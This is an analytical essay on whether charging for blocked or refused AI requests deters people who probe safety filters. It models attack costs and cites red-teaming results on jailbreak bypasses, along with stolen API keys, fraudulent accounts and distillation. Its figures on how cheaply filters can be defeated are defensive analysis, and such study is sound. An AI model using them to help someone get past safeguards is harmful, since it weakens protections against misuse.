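Reasoning extraction is probably the hardest category to study. In *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic explains that it limited editing around the model's reasoning to protect against distillation, which the charge also partly targets. If extraction attempts fell in the autumn, either measure could be responsible. Excluding accounts opened since August 31 would help separate the two effects, because the editing limits on Fable 5.1 applied by default only to new accounts.

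The rate-limit rule could also distort the result, depending on when it changed. It applies to every category, so the comparison would remove its effect if it slowed all probers equally. But heavy users reach their limits first. If people who extract reasoning send far more requests than people who probe the cybersecurity filter, the rule change would reduce extraction more than probing, and the difference would look like an effect of the charge.

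The choice of categories also introduces a bias, because Anthropic picked those with few measured false positives at the time. If some of those counts were low partly by chance, they would tend to rise afterwards, which could make the charge look less effective than it was.

The June change could allow a different comparison. The release note limited free refusals to the Claude API, so customers on the cloud platforms could serve as the comparison group if those platforms kept charging for a while. But only one week of data would be usable, because Fable 5 then arrived with much broader filters. Anthropic says the list of billed categories may change as it measures and refines its safeguards. The effect of a future change would be much easier to interpret if it involved only one category and Anthropic didn't change the classifier or release a model that month.

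Only Anthropic has the data for most of these tests, and no results have turned up from the company or anyone else, nor have any public customer reactions to the September change. The hidden limits on AI development caused what Willison called a "huge outcry" within days of Fable 5's launch. The return of billing, however, was a single entry in the release notes and covered three categories where Anthropic says it sees few mistakes.

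## Does a charge deter people who try a filter again and again?

There are no figures on how probing changed after September 24, so the best way to estimate the effect of Anthropic's charge is to compare what it costs someone to get past the filter with what success is worth to them. The charge deters them if the cost is higher. Published tests give some idea of the cost. The value is harder to estimate, but for many of the people a provider worries about, it is far more than the total of a few cents per attempt.

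### The expected cost of one success

Consider someone who sends variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. Each attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. Let N be the expected number of attempts. The prober always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and they are back where they started, so

N = 1 + (1 − p)N

which gives N = 1/p. The expected cost is therefore a/p. All of the first n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success within n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

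If a filter lets through one attempt in 2,000, a prober needs 2,000 attempts on average, and those attempts cost nothing if blocks are free. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, so a blocked 500-token prompt costs $0.004 in the billed categories, and 2,000 of them cost $8. At SpaceXSI's violation fee of $0.05, the same attempts cost $100.

| Chance of at least one success | Attempts needed | Cost at $0.004 each | Cost at $0.05 each |
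|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,386 | $5.54 | $69 |
| 63% | 2,000 | $8 | $100 |
| 95% | 5,990 | $24 | $300 |
| 99% | 9,209 | $37 | $460 |

In this model, however many times a prober has failed, they still expect to need another 2,000 attempts, so if it was worth starting, it's worth continuing. Real people have budgets, though, and a larger charge reduces the number of attempts they can afford. With $20, a prober can afford 5,000 blocked attempts at $0.004 each and has a 92% chance of success. At $0.05 each, they can afford only 400, and the chance falls to 18%.

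Researchers who measure the strength of safeguards use the same formula. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, divides the average spending per target by the success rate and compares the result with the cost of attacking an undefended model. Under this formula, doubling the price of an attempt raises the expected cost as much as halving its chance of success. In theory, a provider can therefore get the same protection from a charge as from a better filter.

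Success rates vary widely between systems. In a month-long public contest, the security company Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave, of which 62,000, or one in 29, succeeded. At that average rate, a success would cost about 12 cents at $0.004 per attempt, or $1.45 at $0.05. Both are small sums, but the contest tested harmful actions by AI agents and pooled weak models with strong ones, so a specialised biology filter could be much harder to beat.

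### What a success is worth

A prober who weighs costs against benefits carries on as long as a/p is less than V, the value of a success, so the charge deters them only if a is greater than p × V. The next table applies this to four kinds of prober, again with one success in 2,000 attempts. The values are assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the differences.

| Prober | Assumed value of a success | Charge per block needed to deter | Does $0.004 deter? | Does $0.05 deter? |
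|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | $5 | $0.0025 | Yes | Yes |
| Reseller | $1,000 | $0.50 | No | No |
| Criminal group | $50,000 | $25 | No | No |
| Rival laboratory | $1 million | $500 | No | No |

Curious users mostly want to see whether they can get past the filter. A five-dollar charge may be too low to deter those who enjoy the challenge, and a small charge could even make the attempt feel like a service they have paid for. Still, many of them would presumably stop once their charges added up to the price of a lunch.

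The other three gain more because they can use a success many times. A bypass that works on most harmful requests in a subject, which researchers call a universal jailbreak, is worth much more than one forbidden answer. A reseller who sells it to 50 people for $20 each takes in $1,000, so the $8 or $100 spent finding it is a minor expense.

The $50,000 for a criminal group comes from OpenAI's reward for finding and reporting such a bypass of its biology safeguards. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised that reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The estimate is rough because the reward reflects what the information is worth to the defender, and a criminal group might earn much more or much less from it.

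A rival laboratory wants training data. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange had a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the exchanges would cost about $704,000 at Fable 5.2's prices. If Anthropic had blocked a further 800,000 requests before any output, charging for them would have added $3,200, or less than half a percent. That is unlikely to deter a laboratory willing to pay for millions of answers.

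### Probers learn, and some of their attempts were never free

The assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success is unrealistic, because the prober can use what they learn about the filter from a block to choose the next attempt. If the chance starts at one in 2,000 and doubles after every 100 failures, the expected number of attempts falls from 2,000 to about 370. Those attempts cost $1.48 at $0.004 each, or about $18 at the violation fee.

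Some people are also much more likely to get past a filter. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, reports about ten times as many reusable bypasses for some models with expert guidance as without it. If expertise makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, an expert pays $10 in violation fees for each success while a beginner pays $100.

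A prober can also practise on an open model run on their own computer, where they pay only for hardware and electricity, however often the model refuses. If practice raises the chance of success on the paid service to one in 50, the expected charge for one success there is 20 cents at the token price, or $2.50 in fees. It isn't clear how often practice helps this much. An open model's refusals may have little in common with a commercial provider's private classifier, so a trick that works on one may fail on the other.

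The simple model also treats every failure as a block before output. In reality a filter lets many probes through, and the model then gives an answer that is harmless, vague or useless to the prober. Customers paid for those answers even when blocks were free. If b is the share of attempts that the filter blocks, the average cost of an attempt is

b × (cost of a block) + (1 − b) × (cost of an answered request)

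On Fable 5.2, a 500-token prompt with a 300-token answer costs $0.016. If the filter blocks half of 2,000 such attempts, they cost $16 in total when blocks are free and $20 when Anthropic charges for them. The charge raises the prober's bill by a quarter, a much smaller change than the jump from nothing to $8 in the simple model. The September change made no difference for a prober whose attempts are mostly refused mid-stream, because Anthropic already charged for those refusals.

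A flat fee has a larger effect. On Grok 4.7, an answered request of the same size costs $0.0028. If half of 2,000 attempts were blocked, the total would be $2.80 if blocks were free and $52.80 with the violation fee, about 19 times as much.

### What automated probing has cost in tests

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's announcement, estimated what an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find a reusable bypass. Their definition requires it to work on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. In outline, they multiply three quantities:

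price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The simple model omits the last factor. A bypass that works once may have worked by luck, so an attacker who wants a dependable one has to keep testing it after the first success. Timm and colleagues allowed about a hundred attempts to confirm each promising candidate. They compared an attacker who drops weak candidates early with one who tests every candidate in full.

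| Model | Attacker who drops weak candidates early | Attacker who tests everything in full |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The tests found no reusable bypass in biology for any of the four models. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding a bypass of the kind they tested, if one exists, would cost at least that much.

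FAR.AI's announcement gives lower figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 overall and $24 for its weakest subject. Each is the total spent on testing divided by the number of bypasses found. The technical report instead estimates the cost of finding the first bypass and corrects for bypasses that are minor variations of each other. Neither source gives a market price, and an attacker without FAR.AI's tools would have to build something similar first.

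The estimated cost of an attack rises in proportion to the price per attempt, so these estimates give a sense of how much a charge could achieve. The price per attempt would have to rise about 140-fold to bring Grok 4.5's cheapest subject up to the $14,200 floor. An attacker could also offset part of any increase by dropping weak candidates early, which cuts the cost of attacking Grok by a factor of four to seven. The estimates use token prices and leave out SpaceXSI's fee, which would raise the total only for attempts that the company catches before generation. A charge for blocks therefore adds little when a filter is easy to get past because it blocks few attempts.

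*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI systems, reports that automated probing found a reusable bypass of Anthropic's classifiers after about 660,000 queries, at a cost of $330. Finding one for GPT-5's input classifier took about 800,000 queries and cost $210. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added defences specifically against this method.

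At that scale, a flat fee starts to matter. The queries cost AISI well under a tenth of a cent each. If half of them had been blocked, a $0.05 fee on each block would have added $16,500 to the bill for Anthropic's classifiers and $20,000 to the bill for GPT-5's. A $0.004 fee would have added $1,320 and $1,600. Any of these sums would probably deter an amateur, but they would not deter a criminal group that expects to earn $50,000 unless its other costs were already high.

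### Labour often costs more than tokens

Those other costs can be very high. AISI spent months developing its method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. If the work took three months at an assumed $10,000 a month, labour would have cost $30,000, about 90 times the $330 spent on queries. Adding $16,500 in violation fees would bring the total close to $47,000. With a reward of $50,000, those fees could make the project no longer worth starting.

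But that holds only for the first target. Once the attacker has the software, attacking another filter takes much less new work, and the charge is again small compared with the reward. AISI's accounts were also exempt from bans, so this comparison doesn't include the effect of bans on an ordinary attacker.

Most of the cost of probing by hand is labour, whether paid or the prober's own time. If a prober's time is worth $30 an hour and each attempt takes two minutes, labour costs $1 per attempt, or $2,000 for 2,000 attempts. Anthropic's charge adds 0.4% to that, and SpaceXSI's adds 5%.

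Even experts need hours to get past the best filters. AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). According to a UK government summary of the institute's work, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. For anyone paying experts by the hour, this increase raised the cost of a bypass far more than a charge of a few cents per attempt could.

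Anthropic's own tests took longer still. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated that outside testers spent about 4,720 hours attacking its first classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report. The estimate relies partly on hours the testers reported themselves, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. For the newer system, Cunningham and colleagues reported more than 1,700 hours of testing in which no attack got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

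At $50 an hour, 1,700 hours of work would cost $85,000. One blocked attempt a minute would add $408 at $0.004 each, or $5,100 in violation fees. The hourly rate overstates the cost of time for hobbyists, who may regard probing as entertainment. The charge may be the only cost they notice, which is another reason to expect it to deter casual probers most.

### When someone else pays

These calculations all assume that the prober pays the bill. If they pay only a share s of each charge, their expected cost is s × a/p. With a stolen API key, s is zero, so the prober pays nothing whether the provider charges half a cent or $500.

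An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and anyone who copies it can usually send requests at that customer's expense. Developers often publish keys by accident. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in code published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Leaks of Claude keys rose by 220%. The total includes secrets for databases and other services that developers use alongside AI models, so only some of them would let a thief send prompts to a model.

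Thieves can use a working key quickly. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, has handled cases where criminals added exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. The accounting firm KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month, until a thief ran up more than $82,000 on its Google key in 48 hours. That sum would cover 1.64 million violation fees of $0.05, over 800 times as many as the prober in the simple model needs.

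Thefts can also involve many requests. Shivam (2026), reporting on research by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a case with nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. At $0.05 each, that many blocked requests would cost the victim nearly $10,000.

None of these reports says that the thieves were probing safety filters, and most stolen access probably goes to people who want cheap AI. GitGuardian, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike also sell protection against this kind of theft, so they have a reason to emphasise it. But the reports do show that stolen access is common and easy for buyers to find. According to Unit 42, resellers known as "transfer stations" advertise access to leading models at a fraction of the retail price, many of them on Chinese-language marketplaces. A prober who buys at a tenth of the official rate would expect to pay 80 cents where an ordinary customer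 pays $8.

The victim of the theft pays the rest of the charges, and Unit 42 says that companies have very little recourse to recover the money. A charge for blocked requests can therefore increase the victim's loss without costing the thief anything.

A charge could still limit a thief if the key's owner has set a spending limit. A $500 limit covers 125,000 blocked attempts at $0.004 each or 10,000 at $0.05, while free blocks never use it up. A sudden rise in spending may also alert the owner. Both protections depend on the controls staying in place, and Unit 42 warns that attackers who take over a developer's account can remove billing limits and switch off alerts.

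Free credits weaken a charge in a similar way, except that the provider bears the cost. If a provider gives each new customer a $5 credit, this covers 1,250 blocked prompts at $0.004 each, so a prober who needs 2,000 attempts can get them free by opening two accounts. At $0.05 each, the credit covers only 100 blocked prompts, and the prober needs 20 accounts. The obstacle is then opening enough accounts, and the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's distillation case suggest that a well-organised group can do that.

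Some services require no account. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes free services on which users only have to put up with rate limits. They mostly offer older or smaller models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, so they are a poor substitute for someone who needs the best model available. They may be enough for someone who wants practice or has a question that a weaker model can answer.

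### Which probers a few cents can deter

A charge of $0.004 can deter people who pay with their own money, have no particular use for the answer and would need thousands of attempts. It also discourages careless automation, such as a script left running overnight because blocked requests are free. A charge of $0.05 can also deter hobbyists with a budget of about $20 and people who run very large automated searches without a clear way to profit from them.

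A charge would probably deter some people whom providers would rather keep. Unpaid independent researchers who test filters to report weaknesses have the same costs as hobbyists and no criminal income to cover them. Unless the provider gives them free access or a realistic chance of a reward, a charge would discourage them more than it discourages criminal groups.

Neither charge is likely to stop a reseller, a criminal group or a rival laboratory that has a valuable use for a bypass. Skilled attackers need fewer attempts, and people using stolen keys don't pay for any. In the worked example, the charge would have to be $25 per block to deter a group expecting $50,000 from a bypass. No provider could reasonably charge that much to a customer whose harmless request its filter blocked by mistake.

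Even people deterred by the charge may move to another service. FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try several others, and it found in tests that the weakest can be more than a hundred times cheaper to defeat. Anthropic would benefit because fewer people would be testing its filter, but the public might be no safer.

A charge is most useful to a provider whose filter is already strong, because the expected cost of a bypass is the charge per attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts needed. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, a bypass costs an average of $4,000 at $0.004 per attempt and $50,000 at $0.05, as much as OpenAI's reward. If one attempt in 29 succeeds, the same charges bring the average cost to only about $0.12 and $1.45.

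## What happened when other services charged for failed or forbidden attempts?

Those calculations assume that people weigh a charge against what they hope to gain. The best evidence on whether they do comes from other services. An email company bills for the spam it blocks, and card networks charge for repeated attempts at declined payments. A proposal from the 1990s would have put a price on every email, and an experiment at Israeli day-care centres tested the effect of fines.

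### Billing for blocked spam

MailChannels filters outgoing email for web hosts and software platforms, which may have thousands of users of their own. It bills these customers for every message they submit, including the ones it blocks. Its chief executive, Ken Simpson, explains the policy in *Why We Charge for Rejected Emails*.

Simpson argues that if blocked messages were free, a host would have no urgent reason to act when a user started sending spam. MailChannels would stop the messages, and the host's reputation and bill would stay the same. The spammer would keep trying, and others would sign up once the host became known for tolerating abuse. A host that pays for blocked messages has a reason to find out who is sending them. MailChannels' alerts identify the users responsible, so the host can suspend them or tighten its sign-up process.

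Simpson reports that customers who act on the alerts end up with less abuse and lower bills, and that the company has seen this across hundreds of customers, but he gives no figures. Even with figures, the comparison would be weak, because hosts that respond quickly to alerts are probably better run in other ways and might have had less spam without the charge.

Simpson admits that a host is, in a narrow sense, paying for someone else's bad behaviour. But the host can stop that behaviour, which makes the policy plausible. The closest AI equivalent is a company that builds a chatbot on Claude and finds that some of its users are probing the filter. The company pays for the refusals, and if it records which user sent each request, it can close the probing users' accounts. When someone probes from their own account, no intermediary can step in this way.

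### Fees for retrying a declined card

When a bank declines a card payment, the merchant can submit it again. Many retries are reasonable, since an empty account may have money in it a few days later. Others come from criminals who use a merchant's website to test guessed card numbers, expiry dates and security codes until a combination works. Their guessing resembles filter probing because each failure rules out one combination.

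Before Visa charged merchants for retrying a declined payment, it allowed them four retries in 16 days, but they often went far beyond that. Visa's *New Rules and Fees to Enhance Ecosystem Risk Performance* (2019), a bulletin for Latin America, raised the limit to 15 retries in 30 days and announced a charge for each one after that. From April 2021, the charge would be $0.10, or $0.25 if the merchant and the card's issuer were in different countries. Visa would charge for even the first retry if the issuer had indicated that it would never approve the card, for example because the card was stolen.

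Visa designed two of the fees for behaviour that is especially close to probing. One applies to payments that fail because the card details are wrong, but only after a merchant has had 10,000 such failures in 30 days, which allows for ordinary typing mistakes. The other applies when a merchant or its bank changes the data in a declined request and resubmits it, much as a user might reword a blocked prompt. Visa says some resubmit altered requests to find gaps in the issuer's controls.

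The limits and amounts have changed since then. According to PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties*, Visa now allows 20 retries in 30 days before it charges the same $0.10 or $0.25. Mastercard allows 10 in 24 hours or 35 in 30 days, and then charges $0.50 in the United States. Paya's *Mastercard excessive authorization attempts* told merchants that the 24-hour limit would fall from 20 declined attempts to 10 in October 2022.

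In *New Developments for Transaction Processing Excellence* (2020), Mastercard says the sole purpose of its monitoring is to stop excessive attempts. But no published figures from either network have been found on how the fees affected retries or card testing.

Fees for excessive retries seem to have led payment processors to block many hopeless retries automatically, though the evidence is indirect. After Visa's fee took effect, Stripe began blocking retries beyond the 15th if they had little chance of success, according to its *Payment blocked due to excessive retries*. TabaPay, another processor, describes similar blocking in *Excessive Retry Rules* and says it saves clients hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $0.10 each, a saving of $100,000 would mean a million fewer chargeable retries, but TabaPay has an interest in advertising a large saving.

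Card testing is a harder case because the criminal doesn't pay. Visa charges the merchant's bank, and banks such as TD pass the cost on to merchants, as TD's *Excessive Transaction Attempts, PCN Compliance Integrity Fees and Advice Decline Fees* shows. Suppose a criminal makes 300,000 failed guesses in a month through one shop's website. Under the 2019 schedule, the shop would owe $0.10 each for 290,000 of them, or $29,000. The shop would have a strong reason to improve its defences, but the criminal could move to another shop.

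Visa also has a separate monitoring programme, which flags merchants with at least 300,000 card-testing transactions a month if these make up at least 20% of their payment requests, and requires measures to reduce the risk (Visa, 2025). It isn't clear whether flagged merchants also pay fines. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) says there are no fines for exceeding the limit "at this time", while Checkout.com's *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program* lists $8 for each dispute or fraud report.

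A fee also can't change the behaviour of merchants who don't understand it. In March 2025 the UK's payments regulator, the PSR, found that a lack of clear information about card fees in general had imposed costs on merchants. Developers could have similar trouble understanding Anthropic's charge, which depends on the category of a refusal and when it arrives.

### A price on every email

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring people who send email to spend computing time on it. In hashcash, the best-known scheme of this kind, the sender's computer has to find a string of characters that gives a particular kind of result when put through a standard formula. This takes many guesses, but the recipient can check the string almost instantly. The string includes the recipient's address and the time, so the sender can't reuse it. The extra computing would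 hardly matter to someone sending a few emails, but a spammer sending millions would need a great deal of computing power.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to deter spam. They didn't favour charging real money instead. When they presented an earlier version of the work, they estimated that charging one cent per email would cost $91 billion a year, which is consistent with their estimate of 25 billion legitimate emails a day.

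Their first calculation is about a spammer's profits. A computer, its electricity and its internet connection cost the spammer about $1 a day, and the spammer wants to earn another $1 a day from each machine. Advertisers had paid as much as 0.1 cents per email in the past, and might do so again if spam became scarce. At that price, the spammer needs to send 2,000 emails a day from each machine. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so to keep a machine below that number, each puzzle has to take at least

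86,400 / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds

Spammers would buy fast machines, while other people would use the ones they had. Even with the best puzzles available, the fastest machines were about four times as quick as the slowest, so a puzzle hard enough to limit a spammer to 2,000 emails a day would limit some ordinary users to about 500. That is only about eight times the average of 60 legitimate emails a computer sent each day, not counting mailing lists.

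The second calculation assumes that spammers use other people's computers, as many already did. If they controlled a million machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, about four times the average, so the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

Laurie and Clayton then looked at one weekday's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most sent very little, but a minority sent far more than the average.

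| | Spammers buy their own machines | Spammers control a million hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per spamming machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Legitimate customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because many people switch on their computers and send several emails at once, while a spammer's machines can solve puzzles all day. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email wasn't workable. They argued that a plausible scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between the work honest senders do and the work attackers can do.

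Adam Back, who invented hashcash, objected that the calculation left out schemes that charge only for the first message to a new contact. Laurie accepted in a mailing list reply that this might change the numbers but said it would add a lot of complications (Laurie, 2004, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*).

Charging for blocked AI requests has an important advantage over email postage because most harmless requests never incur the charge. Suppose a filter blocks 1,999 of every 2,000 probes and one in 1,000 harmless requests. A prober then pays about 1,000 times as much per request in charges for blocks as an honest customer. But if the filter blocks 15% of harmless requests in some specialist field, a prober pays only about seven times as much as an honest specialist, which is within the range of four to eight that Laurie and Clayton considered far too small.

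The problem of hijacked machines applies more directly to AI services. A spammer who controls someone else's computer can make it solve the puzzles, just as a prober with a stolen API key can leave the key's owner to pay for blocked requests.

### The day-care fine

A charge can backfire even when the person responsible pays it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied 10 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least 10 minutes late. The other four centres, the control group, had no fine.

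The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than the 15 to 20 shekels a babysitter earned in an hour. It was the same however late the parents were. The centres dropped it at the start of the seventeenth week.

| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
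| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine, and it didn't fall when they removed it.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't rule out either with their data. One is that the fine let parents regard the time a teacher spent waiting as a service they had paid for, rather than a favour they felt bad about.

The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents believed about the owners. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were late, so they may have worried that a centre would eventually exclude their child. In a simple model, some owners are strict enough to do this and others will only impose a fine. Parents don't know which kind they are dealing with, so they limit how late they are. When an owner introduces a fine, parents conclude that she is the lenient kind. If being late is worth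 more to them than the fine, they come late more often, and they continue after the fine ends because they still believe that nothing worse will happen.

### How reliable is the result?

Critics have questioned the study's data. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the experiment had run as described. Econlib, an economics website, quotes his complaints that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers.

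Chance variation is unlikely to explain the whole result. Average lateness rose by more than 70% at every centre with the fine, while the largest increase at any centre without it was about 16%. *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a blog discussion, includes the objection that lateness varied a lot between centres and that four weeks may be too short to establish what was normal. At one centre, the weekly counts before the fine were 10, 3, 14 and 9.

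*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres, and this time the managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness again rose with the fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. The follow-up answers some of the criticism, but the same two researchers ran it.

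Other researchers have described the day-care situation to people in online surveys and asked what they would do. In these surveys, fines reduced lateness, and respondents went back to their earlier answers once the fine ended. People may act differently when they are actually stuck at work, but the result is a reason not to expect every small fine to backfire.

A French town had more success with a different kind of fine. Deschamps and Pénin (*La construction d'une sanction*, 2014) studied 32 municipal children's centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. From January 2013, parents paid €1 to €10, depending on their income, for each quarter of an hour they were late, although the town forgave a single short delay. An hour's delay cost a couple on the minimum wage €12, more than either of them earned in an hour. The town also warned that it might exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly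 late.

Late pickups fell by 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96. The estimate is based on records from only 11 centres, and there was no control group. At those 11 centres, lateness fell by 42% between January–May 2012 and the same months of 2013, though it rose at three of them. The town had also consulted parents for a year and explained how lateness affected staff, so the study can't separate the effect of the charge from that of the warning or the consultation. The town never excluded a child.

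### A fine or a permit?

A charge of $0.004 for a blocked request could have the same effect as the fine in Haifa. Someone who had worried about losing their account over repeated refusals could see the charge on a price list and conclude that the provider doesn't mind, as long as they pay. SpaceXSI's $0.05 charge is explicitly a violation fee, but that may not prevent the effect, since the parents in Haifa also knew they were paying a fine.

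The guilt explanation probably applies to fewer probers than parents. Parents had to face a teacher who wanted to go home, while a prober deals with an automated filter. Criminals are unlikely to have felt guilty, but curious users and hobbyists might have, and a charge could make probing feel more acceptable to them.

Another difference is that parents who paid the fine got extra childcare every time, while a prober who pays for a blocked request gets only a clue about the filter. A blocked request is therefore less worth paying for than a late pickup, unless the prober expects one of the next attempts to succeed.

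If the information explanation is right, a provider should make clear that a charge doesn't replace other penalties. Adding a warning like the one OpenAI sends before it cuts off access to GPT-5 would give customers less reason to think that the charge was the worst that could happen. The result in Asnières is consistent with this, although the fines there were also much larger relative to what parents gained by being late.

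### Which cases are most like AI services?

| Case | Who pays | How accurate is the detection? | Size of the charge beside the gain | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MailChannels | The host, not the spammer | Depends on a spam filter, but blocked and delivered messages both count | Costs the spammer nothing | Less abuse, according to the company |
| Card retries | The merchant, even if a criminal made the attempts | An exact count of declines | High for a retry that is unlikely to work; costs a card tester nothing | Processors block some retries; effect on card testing unknown |
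| Email puzzles | Every sender, or the owner of a hijacked machine | No detection | Too low to stop profitable spam without blocking honest senders | Calculation only |
| Haifa day-care centres | The late parent | Staff record the time | Less than an hour of babysitting | Lateness doubled |
| Asnières children's centres | The late parent | Staff record the time by a radio-controlled clock | Up to €40 for an hour | Lateness fell by about 40% |
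| Blocked AI requests | The account holder, who may not be the prober | A classifier's estimate of risk | Tiny beside a valuable bypass | Unknown |

The biggest difference is that an AI customer often can't tell why a classifier blocked a request, while a parent can check a clock and a merchant can count declined payments. This matters less when a block costs the same as any other request, as it does at MailChannels and in Anthropic's billed categories. A customer blocked by mistake then pays the normal price but gets no answer. With a violation fee, the customer also pays a penalty for the provider's mistake.

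Visa's allowance of 10,000 failures is one way to deal with uncertain detection. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceXSI publishes a similar allowance. One for AI requests would have to be much smaller. If one probe in 2,000 gets through, a prober allowed 10,000 blocked requests without charge would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through before paying anything.

The experience of MailChannels and the card processors is most relevant to businesses that resell AI or build it into their products. These businesses pay the bill and can limit what their users send, so even charges of a few cents each could add up to enough to make them act. Individual probers are more like the parents in Haifa, since they decide for themselves whether another attempt is worth the price.

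## What do rate limits, bans and hidden blocks do that a charge cannot?

Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's charges are too small to deter anyone with a valuable use for a bypass. Providers can also limit how fast a prober can send requests, close the prober's account, or hide the fact that they have blocked anything. Rate limits and bans work even on a thief who uses a stolen key and doesn't pay the charges, because the limit applies to the key and the key stops working when the provider closes the account.

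### A daily cap

Suppose a provider allows each account 100 attempts a day on a sensitive subject, and one attempt in 2,000 gets through. A prober then needs 20 days on average for one success, and ten accounts reduce that to two days.

| Chance of at least one success | Attempts needed | With one account | With ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,386 | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| 63% | 2,000 | 20 days | 2 days |
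| 95% | 5,990 | 60 days | 6 days |
| 99% | 9,209 | 92 days | 9 days |

The delay is most useful if the provider keeps changing its filter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to fix newly discovered bypasses. The prober in the earlier example, whose chance of success doubles after every 100 failures, needs about 370 attempts. If each daily update made everything they had learned useless, a cap of 100 attempts a day would keep their chance at one in 2,000 per attempt, and they would need 2,000 attempts again. A real update would probably undo only some of their progress.

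Ordinary rate limits are poorly suited to slowing filter probing, because they must allow for businesses that send thousands of requests an hour. A separate limit on the number of refused requests per account would slow probers without affecting customers whose requests go through. OpenAI does something similar with checks that delay responses. If an account sends many biology or cybersecurity requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run these extra checks on everything the account sends to two of its GPT-5.6 models, including requests on other subjects. Further risky requests extend the period. If each check took 30 seconds, 2,000 attempts made one after another would take nearly 17 hours longer, although a program that sends many requests at once could avoid most of the wait.

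### The price of a lost account

A banned prober needs a new account to continue. Suppose a replacement costs F, including any phone number, payment card and time it takes, and each account survives n flagged requests. If the filter flags every failed attempt, bans add F/n to the cost of each one. For an account that costs $20 to replace and survives 50 flags, the added cost is $0.40 per failed attempt, which is eight times SpaceXSI's violation fee and 100 times Anthropic's charge for a 500-token prompt.

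If a is the charge per attempt and p the chance of success, the expected cost of a bypass becomes

(a + F/n) / p

| Cost of replacing an account | Flags before a ban | Extra cost per attempt | Extra cost of 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50 | $0.02 | $40 |
| $20 | 50 | $0.40 | $800 |
| $20 | 10 | $2 | $4,000 |
| $200 | 10 | $20 | $40,000 |
| $1,250 | 50 | $25 | $50,000 |

The last row reaches the $25 per attempt needed to deter a criminal group that values a bypass at $50,000. A ban after 50 flags, unlike a charge of that size, costs a customer with three false positives nothing.

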